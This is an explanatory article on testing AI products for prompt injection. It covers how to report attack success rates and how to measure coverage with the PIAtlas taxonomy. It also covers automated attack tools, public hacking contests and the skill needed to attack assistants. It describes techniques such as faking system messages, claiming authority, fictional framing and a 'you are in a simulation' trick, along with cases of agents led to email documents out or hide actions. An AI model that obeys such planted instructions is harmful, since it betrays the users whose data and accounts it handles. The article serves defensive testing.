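In a conventional report, a single proof of concept is enough because the developer can run it again and get the same result. With an AI product, the attack may fail when the developer tries it, but a single success still proves that it is possible, for example if the server log shows that the assistant emailed a contract to a stranger. However, the developer can't tell from one success whether the attack works every time or once in 500, and will have no earlier success rate to compare with after attempting a fix.

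*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the headings that Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe attacks. They cover the system, the person the testers are imitating, the tactics and techniques, the steps needed to reproduce the attack, the weakness and the impact. In one example, which is close to the mailbox assistant, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises mail shows the user a malicious link.

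These headings work well for explaining an attack, but none of them covers how often it works. In a case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a model that reads images usually refused illegal requests in plain text but "often complied" when the same instructions appeared in an image. "Often" is enough to show the developer where the problem lies, but it gives no original rate to compare against. If the model complied in 4 runs out of 20 after a repair, nobody could tell whether it had improved.

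A fuller record for the mailbox assistant might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Assistant as deployed on 6 October 2026, with the model version that the service returned for each run |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, extended thinking off, guardrails on |
| Context | New session each time, with the test mailbox restored to the same 40 messages |
| Attack | Exact text, placed in the body of an email from an outside address |
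| Attempts | 50 completed runs, plus 2 that timed out |
| Results | Contract sent in 3 runs, draft prepared but not sent in 4, no effect in 43 |
| Judging | Mail server log, then a human reading of all 50 transcripts |

An attack's success rate can depend on the model's settings as well as the model itself. In one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 31.5 per cent with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, and 17.8 per cent without it. The setting made little difference for Opus 5, where the rate was 3.70 per cent with extended thinking and 4.30 per cent without it. If the product's supplier won't disclose a setting, the tester can record it as unknown.

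The transcripts should include the whole context window and every tool call, so that someone else can rejudge the runs under a different rule. Damianakis and Psounis keep a record of each attempt for this reason. They also note versions and dates, because a supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model.

"3 of 50" is more informative than "6 per cent" because it shows how little evidence the percentage is based on. With 3 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. Getting 5 successes in another 50 attempts would therefore not show that the assistant had become less secure.

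The success rate alone doesn't determine how serious the finding is. CAISI's testers found that stealing and deleting the user's files worked less often than simpler tasks, but argued against ignoring it because of the damage it would do. The seriousness also depends on how easily an attacker can try again and whether anyone will notice the failures. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time is a serious threat if the attacker can email every employee unobserved, but less serious if each failure puts the strange instruction in front of someone who will report it.

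### How race conditions compare

Attacks on race conditions, such as the one that lets two money transfers pass the same balance check, also work only some of the time. Testers report the number of attempts for these attacks too. The result can depend on how busy the server is, as a language model's output can at temperature zero.

But a developer can usually make a race condition predictable. If they insert a pause between the check and the transfer in a test copy of the program, the attack will work every time. This also shows them where the fault is. Once they add a lock that stops the second transfer from starting too early, they can work out from the code why the attack must fail, without relying on a long series of failed attempts.

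With the calculations that Thinking Machines developed to remove randomness from a language model, a developer could replay the run in which the assistant sent the contract and get the same result each time. That would help in checking the tester's report, but it would not identify a faulty line of code, because the decision came from billions of numbers that the model also uses for everything else. It also would not show how the assistant would respond to a slightly different email. An attacker would gain nothing by sending the same email twice, but could change a few words and try again.

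## How does a tester know when enough has been tested?

If changing a few words can make a failed attack succeed, a tester could keep rewording emails to the mailbox assistant forever. Ordinary penetration tests also end because time runs out, even though there is more to try. But a web tester can usually state the test's coverage, which is how much of the application it reached, and the owner can then decide whether to pay for more testing.

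### Coverage in ordinary testing

A web tester measures coverage against a list of the application's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests), the parameters each one takes, the user roles to sign in with, and the classes of flaw to look for, which often come from OWASP's guide. If the web pages around the mailbox assistant take 60 parameters, and the tester has accounts for three roles and checks 12 classes of flaw, there are 60 × 3 × 12 = 2,160 combinations. The tester can rule out many of these, since a search box, for example, needs no test for weak password rules. The tester can then report which of the remaining combinations the test missed.

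Programmers often use finer measures on their own code. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of its decisions' possible outcomes that the tests produce. Suppose a payment program makes one decision, whether a payment is going abroad. If it is, the program runs an extra line, which sets a value that every payment needs later. A single test with a payment abroad runs every line, so line coverage is 100 per cent. But it produces only one of the decision's two outcomes, so branch coverage is 50 per cent. A second test, with a domestic payment, would produce the other outcome and crash the program.

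Neither measure proves that a program is correct. Coverage only counts code that exists, so the tests can reach full coverage even if the programmer forgot to check the account balance. Coverage is most useful when it is low, because it then shows which parts nobody has tested.

A tester learns almost nothing about a language model from line coverage, because the code that runs the model performs much the same multiplications for every request. One question about the weather would run nearly all of it. In 2017 Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in *DeepXplore*, a paper about a tool for testing neural networks. A neuron is one of the small calculating units that make up such a network, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The researchers hoped that inputs which activate new neurons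 would exercise new behaviour, much as inputs that run new lines do in ordinary code.

Critics doubted that neuron coverage measured anything useful. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage led to tests that revealed fewer defects and used less natural inputs. Unlike a line of code, whose purpose a programmer can usually explain, a single neuron may contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Someone testing the mailbox assistant from outside could not measure neuron coverage anyway, because they could not see the neurons.

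### Why counting inputs does not work

A tester might instead try to count the texts that an attacker could send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 50 tokens long is:

$$(10^5)^{50}=10^{250}$$

Damianakis and Psounis use this figure to show that no tester, human or automated, could try all of these texts. A machine that had tried a billion texts a second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁷.

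Conventional penetration testers also face too many possible inputs to try them all. A web form that accepts 50 ordinary keyboard characters has about 10⁹⁹ of them. Testers can cope because the database follows a known grammar, in which an apostrophe matters and the letters around it mostly don't, so one test with an apostrophe can stand for an enormous number of others. A language model has no such published rules, so a tester can't be sure which rewordings of an email it will treat alike.

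Trying texts at random would waste almost all the effort. Even people trying to break a system mostly fail. In the data that Damianakis and Psounis collected from two public hacking competitions, only about 2 per cent of the distinct entries achieved their goal. A tester needs a way to sort attacks into groups and sample from each.

### Six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The researchers kept the attacker's request the same, such as having an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: how to read the text, who wrote it, how it ranks against the model's other instructions, how much weight to give the reasons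 for complying, how to judge the request in its situation, and what form of reply to give. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, which gives six classes of attack.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Possible form in an email to the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain command, or one that cancels earlier instructions |
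| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message or a tool's output |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | An instruction in code or in another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the employee's manager, or a false deadline |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A story or game in which the usual rules do not apply |
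| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A demand for a fixed answer that leaves no room to refuse |

The six decisions are a simplified account of how a model behaves, and the researchers do not claim that its internal calculations follow them. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Social engineering, for example, includes claims of authority, emotional appeals and threats.

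To see which classes existing tests use, Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets. They had a language model label 8,663 of them by technique. One of the researchers labelled 300 of these without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels.

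The benchmarks researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents are narrow. InjecAgent and ASB contain two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn contain four. None includes scenario framing attacks. If the mailbox assistant did well on AgentDojo, its developer would still not know whether a stranger could trick it with a story.

Attackers facing a working defence chose a different mix of techniques from the one in the benchmarks. In the LLMail-Inject competition, people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their emails after seeing them fail. Obfuscation appeared in 69 per cent of 4,000 sampled attacks, but in only 5 per cent of the benchmarks' attack templates. Structural spoofing appeared in 76 per cent of the sampled attacks and 35 per cent of the templates, and social engineering in 67 per cent of the attacks and 29 per cent of the templates.

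These averages hide differences between benchmarks. About nine in ten of AgentDojo's 36 templates use spoofing and about as many use social engineering, while none uses scenario framing or output coercion. The competition figures count the techniques attackers tried, and most entries failed, so the figures don't measure which techniques work. Many of the attackers may have disguised their instructions because the assistant had filters, and a product without filters might face plainer attacks.

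### Measuring technique coverage

With a fixed list of techniques, a tester can calculate a percentage much as a programmer does with lines of code. Technique coverage is the share of the listed techniques for which at least one attack succeeded against the target:

$$\text{technique coverage}=\frac{\text{techniques with at least one success}}{\text{techniques on the list}}$$

Line coverage includes every line that runs, whether or not it reveals a bug, whereas technique coverage includes only techniques that worked. Low technique coverage can therefore mean that the product is strong or that the tester tried very little, so a report also needs to give the number of techniques tried.

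Damianakis and Psounis justify the measure with a simple inequality. Let *R* with the subscript *c* be the product's survival rate against a determined attacker who uses only class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and *S* is the set that a test includes, then:

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\;\geq\;\min_{c\in C}R_c$$

A test that covers only some classes of attack will overstate the product's security unless it happens to include the class that works best. Letting an automated attacker choose the technique does not remove this problem, because the attacker may never settle on the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing.

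#### How AutoPI searches

In November 2026, the same two researchers published AutoPI, a tool that searches for attacks by working through PIAtlas. It follows these steps in each scenario.

1. It tries a standard planted instruction, usually one that comes with the benchmark.
2. A language model writes one short attack for each of 132 sub-techniques, which are the original 131 plus one that the researchers added. The model sees the document in which the attack will appear and tries to match its style.
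3. After a failure, a model acting as judge explains what went wrong. The first model then writes up to three new versions that use the same sub-technique.

This allows 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario. To save money, the tool stops at the first success in each scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 then labels each successful attack three times, without being told which technique the writer intended. A technique normally counts if at least two of the three labels agree.

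The researchers ran AutoPI on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and compared it with other automated attackers. They also ran a simpler version that only rewrote the standard instruction. PIMiner uses a library of strategies that it builds beforehand, and Climbing the Hill uses a model trained to write attacks.

| Attacker | Techniques that appeared in a success, out of 34 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
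|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard instruction | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

The success rates are for attackers given no more computing time than the full AutoPI search used, but the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill succeeded in almost twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI search, but with fewer techniques. More than 99 per cent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who saw only those attacks would learn that the assistant trusts such claims too readily, but very little about its other weaknesses.

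All 34 techniques appeared in at least one successful attack on Qwen, including three that never worked in the full AutoPI search but appeared in other tools' successful attacks. This does not prove that each technique works by itself, because many attacks combine several. For example, an emotional appeal may have played no part in the success of an email that also faked a system message.

AutoPI has an obvious advantage here, because it writes attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score them. To check for this, they compared equal numbers of successful attacks. With 98 from each tool, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. They also measured how much the texts differed without using the list. PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's by one measure and more varied by another, although AutoPI led in the harder scenarios,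 where the standard instruction had failed. The sweep seems to find a wider range of attacks, but the headline figures exaggerate the difference.

#### The result against Claude Haiku 5.5

AutoPI had 6 successes in 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, only one more than its nearest rivals. Those successes covered five of the six classes and nine techniques, compared with four classes and seven techniques for Climbing the Hill. With so few successes, one unusual email can add a class, so these results are weak evidence that AutoPI is the better tool.

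A developer can learn more about Haiku from the results. AutoPI had up to 529 attempts in each scenario and worked through the whole list of sub-techniques wherever it kept failing, so a technique coverage of 9 out of 34 does not mean the test was thin. Because AutoPI tried so many techniques, the low number of successes is reassuring, at least for attacks of this kind.

### When the success rate points the wrong way

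A team that judges its testers by their success rate encourages them to repeat whatever works. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester from Google designed to avoid this by dividing the work between two models. One looks for new kinds of vulnerability, and the other confirms and extends those already found. ASPIRE counts two attacks as different vulnerabilities if they differ in what the agent does, how the attacker manipulates it or where the attacker plants the attack text.

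Damianakis and Psounis tested each half of ASPIRE separately. The half that built on earlier successes reached its goal in 45.5 per cent of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The half that looked for new ones reached its goal in only 40.0 per cent of tests but found 81. A tester who compared only the success rates would have chosen the first half, which found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

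The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Of three defences in the ASPIRE experiments, a filter called PIGuard reduced the attack success rate most but removed only 12.5 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden to see whether it still takes the same action, removed 18.8 per cent. None of the three reduced the number of manipulation methods that worked.

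Developers also train models on successful attacks to help them resist new ones, so a narrow search for attacks may make that training less effective. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIPETTE*, published in November. They first ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

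The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. They recorded the result for whichever kind of attack did best. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's instructions in 19 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's did so in 11.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for completing the user's task without carrying out the planted one. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained it to copy what it had done when there was no attack. They also tried a third collection, from PIPETTE's own attack tool, which receives an extra reward for working attacks that use a new strategy. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the attack succeeded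 after training.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of those gaps was larger than two tasks. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in general. The results show that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually produces a worse one. PIPETTE's tool collected the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen) and gave the best defence every time.

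He and colleagues think variety explains the difference. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to keep their attacks varied, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To look past the wording, He and colleagues had a model summarise the strategies in each collection, then used another model to judge how fully those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection from Qwen levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The researchers had not checked these scores against human judgement, and they acknowledge that the collections also differed in size and in how they were gathered. Lack of variety is therefore a plausible but unproven cause.

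Zorz (2026) says in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor claims to have tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many of them were really the same attack.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

A coverage figure can mislead if the list of attack classes behind it is incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis present their six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. To justify a new class, an attack would have to work through a part of the text that no present class includes, appear in at least three independent sources, and meet other conditions. They also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes, and found that none of the 1,488 categories in them required a seventh class. Of these categories, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something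 else, such as the attacker's goal.

This is good evidence that the classes include the attacks people have published, although the researchers did the matching themselves. The matching can't reveal attacks that nobody has described yet. OWASP's guide for web testers has the same limitation, but its categories change slowly compared with attacks on language models. If next year's edition of PIAtlas has 40 techniques and the same 31 succeed against an unchanged product, technique coverage would drop from 91 to 78 per cent.

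A technique may also be too broad to test with one email. Damianakis and Psounis suspect that successful attacks built in the same way lie close together, so a tester who finds one can reach others by rewording it. They checked part of this idea with an embedding model, which places similar texts near each other. They instructed the model to focus on how each attack was constructed, then grouped 4,663 templates by position. The groups matched the technique labels about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. But each benchmark's writing style still had a strong effect on the grouping. Templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques fell into the same group only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for pairs chosen at random.

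The embedding model is also a different model from the one under attack, so the mailbox assistant may treat two emails differently even if they are close together on the embedding model's map. A tester should therefore try several wordings of a technique, and run each one several times, before ruling it out.

Attacks can also combine techniques, and half or more of the benchmark templates use at least three. AutoPI asked for only one sub-technique at a time, and the researchers left deliberate combinations for later work. The 34 techniques make 561 possible pairs and 5,984 possible groups of three. Software testers face the same problem with a program's settings, and often test every pair because testing larger combinations would take too long. The six classes of technique make only 15 pairs, which a tester could reasonably try. Since 77 per cent of the benchmark templates use only one or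 two classes, those pairs would include most published combinations.

By design, PIAtlas doesn't cover how the text reaches the model or what the attacker wants. The product's software may handle an email, a calendar invitation and a shared document differently, so the same words can succeed in one and fail in another. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed thirteen disclosed incidents and found that none used more than three classes. Many of the attacks depended on how the text was delivered, such as in a comment that people don't see. A tester could try all 34 techniques in the body of an email and never discover that the assistant also follows instructions in documents in a shared folder.

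### Counting consequences instead

A tester can also begin with what the agent might do and work back to the attacker's text. ASPIRE first identifies which of the agent's tools bring in outside content, such as a calendar search, and which can cause harm, such as sending mail or saving a note to the agent's memory. It then maps the possible paths between them. For each test, it chooses a consequence, a method of manipulation and a place to plant the text, then writes the attack and an innocent user request that will trigger it.

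In one illustration, He and colleagues plant text in a calendar entry. The agent reads the entry in all four tests and sends an unauthorised email in two. A confirmation step blocks another route, and the route into the agent's memory is still untested. The map records all of this, so a developer can see which routes remain untested as well as which attacks succeeded. He and colleagues also record how far each failed attack got, because an attack that the agent never read calls for a different next test from one that a confirmation step stopped. They do not treat a failed attack as proof that a route is safe.

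A list of consequences resembles a web tester's list of endpoints more than a list of techniques does. Ordinary code defines the tools, so a tester can list them all. If the mailbox assistant has no tool for deleting mail, no wording will make it delete any, and the list grows only when a developer adds a tool or a permission. He et al. report that their tests reached 98.4 per cent of the tools and every source of outside content in the products they examined.

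A tester can list all of the assistant's tools but not all the ways to misuse them. The assistant could use the same mail tool to send a contract to a stranger or the wrong price to a customer. An attacker could also make it leave a warning out of a summary, which requires no tool. The tester has to decide which actions and data matter, and two testers may decide differently.

Counting consequences can also make one weakness look like several. If the assistant trusts any text that looks like a system message, an attacker might use that one trick to send mail, share a document and alter the assistant's memory. ASPIRE would count three vulnerabilities, although the attacker used only one technique. Nine techniques that all produce the same harmless email would look serious if counted by technique but minor if counted by consequence. The developer needs to know both the consequences, to judge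 the damage, and the techniques, to understand what to repair.

A test that covers every combination of class, consequence and place where an attacker can plant text soon becomes large. With six classes, four consequences and five such places, the mailbox assistant has 120 combinations, and running each one 50 times would take 6,000 runs. Automated tools can manage that many, but a person working by hand would have to start with the combinations that could do the most damage.

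When new attempts stop turning up new findings, a tester should try a different method of attack before concluding that the product has no more flaws to find. In AutoPI's results, the version that rewrote the standard instruction found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts per scenario, and up to 500 further attempts added none. Other methods, however, had used all 14 remaining techniques on the list in successful attacks on the same model. The full search found 24 techniques in the first 100 attempts and 7 more after that.

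An owner and a tester can agree on the list of combinations and the number of runs during planning, before anyone knows the results. If time runs out, the tester can list the untested combinations in the report, just as a web tester lists the parameters they did not reach.

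## How much skill does it take to attack an AI product in plain language?

Anyone with an email account can attack the mailbox assistant. The techniques in PIAtlas include posing as a manager, inventing a deadline and telling a story, none of which requires programming. But writing an attack that works is much harder than just writing one. Conventional testers treat a flaw as more urgent if an unskilled attacker could exploit it, so some prompt injections may be less urgent than they look.

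### What ordinary language makes easier

An attacker needs only a browser to attack a chatbot in plain language, whereas exploiting a buffer overflow requires understanding how a program uses memory and writing code to take advantage of it. The chatbot replies within seconds in plain language, so the attacker can often tell from a failed attempt what to change. Anyone who sees a trick on social media can copy it and substitute their own request. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study of people who attack language models, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) write that hacking through natural language, with no particular knowledge of computing, had never been possible before.

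In the best-known example, from December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to call each answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted.

The exchange showed that a stranger could override the dealer's instructions in two messages. The chatbot could only write an acceptance, and the dealer did not hand over a Tahoe, so the exchange did not show that anyone could buy a car that way. It also did not show that the visitor could reach other customers' details. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* counts promises made on the owner's behalf as content failures, which it separates from security failures.

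The same kind of trick can do more harm where other people see the output. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. He explained prompt injection to the person who had shown him the site, and that explanation was all the person needed to make it produce pictures of beheaded people.

An attacker who emails the mailbox assistant has a harder job than one who types to a chatbot. The email attacker never sees the assistant's reply, and learns that an attack has worked only if something arrives at the outside address.

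### How people learn to do it

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They approached the people who posted most about attacking language models, then asked each of them to suggest others. Participants included a penetration tester, several research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked them to demonstrate an attack during the video call, labelled passages in the recordings and grouped the labels. They arrived at 35 techniques, which they sorted into 12 strategies and five families:

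- **Language:** The attacker changes the form of the text, for example by writing it in code or by imitating the markers that separate instructions from a user's words.
- **Rhetoric:** The attacker persuades the model as one might persuade a person, perhaps by starting with a small request and asking for slightly more each time.
- **Possible worlds:** The attacker describes a world in which the usual rules do not apply.
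- **Fictionalising:** The attacker asks for a poem, a game or a forum post, or gives the model a role to play.
- **Stratagems:** The attacker makes use of how the product works, for instance by regenerating an answer until a better one appears or by asking the model itself for ideas.

Most techniques in the rhetoric, possible worlds and fictionalising families require only the ability to write. Some techniques in the language family require technical knowledge, such as how a model divides text into tokens. Inie and colleagues say that stratagems also often involve some awareness of how a model computes its answers.

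Participants learned mainly from one another. They found tricks on Twitter, on Reddit and in private chat groups, altered them and posted the results. One participant compared this to improvised comedy, in which performers keep passing the same idea back and forth. Professionals also worked this way. A member of a company's red team said the team had begun with academic methods but later did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months".

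Most participants outside the professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They relied on trial and error and on a feel, developed through practice, for what a model would accept. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, and several thought they should.

The researchers deliberately sought out the most active attackers, so the study shows how those people worked but not how many beginners gave up. Inie and colleagues cite a later experiment by Yu and others with 92 people of varied backgrounds. Some participants with no computing training or experience with language models jailbroke the models, but those who rated their jailbreaking knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

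The interviews also took place when models were much easier to attack. Many of the demonstrated techniques no longer work on popular models, partly because attackers published them and developers responded.

### What public contests show

Contest organisers record failures as well as successes, so their figures give a better idea of how hard the attacks are.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest with ten challenges. In each, a developer's prompt gave a model a job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and entrants had to make it print "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for "defeated") or reveal a hidden key. Entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days, although the organisers had thought their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

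Entrants could practise on a web page before submitting attacks for a score. On the practice page, 7.7 per cent of attempts succeeded. Among formal submissions the figure was 83.2 per cent, because entrants mostly submitted attacks they already knew would work. The second figure alone therefore makes the contest look easier than it was.

In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. People could clearly start without much preparation, although visitors to a hacker conference are not typical of the public.

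In later contests, entrants attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that the security firm Gray Swan held in the spring of 2025, with 44 scenarios that used simulated tools. In one scenario, entrants had to make a shopping assistant with access to the user's age buy a gun for a 14-year-old. Entrants saw results immediately but did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. An AI system judged each entry, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants repeatedly got all 22 models to break their rules.

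The 41 scenarios in the AutoPI experiment came from the IPI Arena, which began as another Gray Swan contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Entrants wrote text for one place in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. To succeed, the text had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

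| Contest | Prizes | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | $37,500 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Gray Swan agent contest | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| IPI Arena | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The contests used different models and tasks, so the falling percentages do not measure how much safer models have become. They do show that most attempts fail, even when people compete for money. Damianakis and Psounis's figure of about 2 per cent for distinct entries comes from two other contests, LLMail-Inject and one held for the machine-learning security conference SaTML.

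Many people can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low, because each person can try many times. In the IPI Arena, the average entrant made about 585 attempts and succeeded about 19 times. Entrants varied widely around that average, though, and Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

### Finding a trick, copying it and doing damage

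"Anyone can do it" could mean that anyone can discover a working attack, that anyone can reuse one, or that anyone can cause serious harm with one. The contests provide different evidence about each claim.

Few entrants discovered attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful entries for groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. Each of the next three groups also came from a single person, while the fifth, with 19 attacks, came from several people.

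Reusing an attack can be much easier. Zou and colleagues describe a template with a blank for the harmful task. It worked for 58 per cent of the tasks they tried on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. They also collected 4,700 successful attacks from their contest and tried them on 19 models. One attempt per task broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100 per cent for most models. Someone with that collection would have needed very little skill to attack the agents of 2025.

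Copied attacks work less well on stronger models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the IPI Arena on every model in the contest. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, but only 2.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen worked on Opus. The 44 that had originally beaten Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. To beat a strong model, an unskilled attacker therefore needs an attack that someone more skilled has used successfully on a similar model, and that the developer has not yet responded to. Gray Swan gave the companies the attacks on their own models so that they could respond.

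The contests provide the least evidence about real damage. IPI Arena entrants could read the whole conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would first have to find out details such as a tool's name or an email's identifier.

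The concealment rule made the contest harder than some real attacks, so the contest's success rates might understate the risk from a thief who knows the system well and does not mind being noticed afterwards.

Someone who wants to steal a contract through the mailbox assistant must know that the company uses one and describe the document well enough for the search to find it. The attacker's email must reach the inbox, and the employee must make a request that leads the assistant to read that email. The attacker also needs a use for the contract. A former employee may already know most of this, but a stranger with a copied template may know none of it. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble needs less information, because telling the assistant to send every customer a rude reply doesn't require knowing a document's name.

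Indirect attacks also succeeded more often in the 2025 contest, in 27.1 per cent of sessions compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. But the entrants could see what the agent did and revise their text, which a stranger sending an email usually cannot do.

People are already planting instructions on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. These counts confirm that many people can write an injection, but they do not show whether any agent followed one.

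Unskilled people can therefore do harm when the model is weak, a working trick is public and the output itself is the harm, as on the children's story website. Stealing a particular document through a strong model still takes skill, inside knowledge or a lot of luck. An automated tool can reword the attacker's prompts, which reduces the writing skill required but does not supply inside knowledge.

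### Which attacker should a test imitate?

During planning, the owner and the tester need to agree on what the imagined attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker can make and whether the attacker can see the results, because a description like "an outsider" is too vague. For the mailbox assistant, one part of the test might imitate a curious employee with a free afternoon and a few tricks found online. Another might imitate a fraudster who can send emails but cannot see the assistant's replies. A third might give a skilled tester the system prompt, the list of tools and a private copy of the product to practise on.

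The owner has an urgent problem if the curious employee's tricks work, but learns little about skilled attackers if they fail. It is more reassuring when the well-informed tester fails, so if the assistant can do something irreversible, an owner who can afford only one kind of test should probably choose the well-informed tester.

NVIDIA says that a harmful result after a single sentence often causes more concern than one that takes a long and complex conversation to produce. That makes sense if each attacker has to repeat the work, but a beginner may need only a minute to copy an attack that took an expert a week to find. A tester should therefore separately record how long the attack took to find and how much someone would have to change to use it on another employee or company. To check how much would have to change, the tester can give the text to a colleague who was not involved.

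### Who belongs on the test team?

A good writer with no security training might get the mailbox assistant to misbehave, but miss that the same weakness exposes every document the employee can open. NVIDIA says security testing of models usually requires people with a traditional security background, who can build on a finding and judge its effects. Testing for harmful content also requires specialists in law, ethics or the relevant subject.

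Programming also helps. The HackAPrompt challenges required only text, but Schulhoff and colleagues report that some entrants built their own software to share prompts within a team, test them in large numbers and partly automate shortening them. A team testing a company's product needs similar software, at least to keep records, which most of the people in the interview study did not have.

The IPI Arena results are also a reason to use more than one attacker. All 63 attacks in the group that used the simulation trick came from one person, though other entrants could have found it independently. A lone tester may keep returning to a favourite approach and miss others that would occur to somebody else. Two testers could work separately for the first day, so that neither copies the other too soon, and then share their findings.

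The team should also include people who speak the languages the product handles. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of attack prompts. The researchers note that most of these collections rely on English and warn of risks when conversations cross languages and cultures. Testers have to measure on the product itself whether attacks in other languages succeed more often, because interviews cannot show this.

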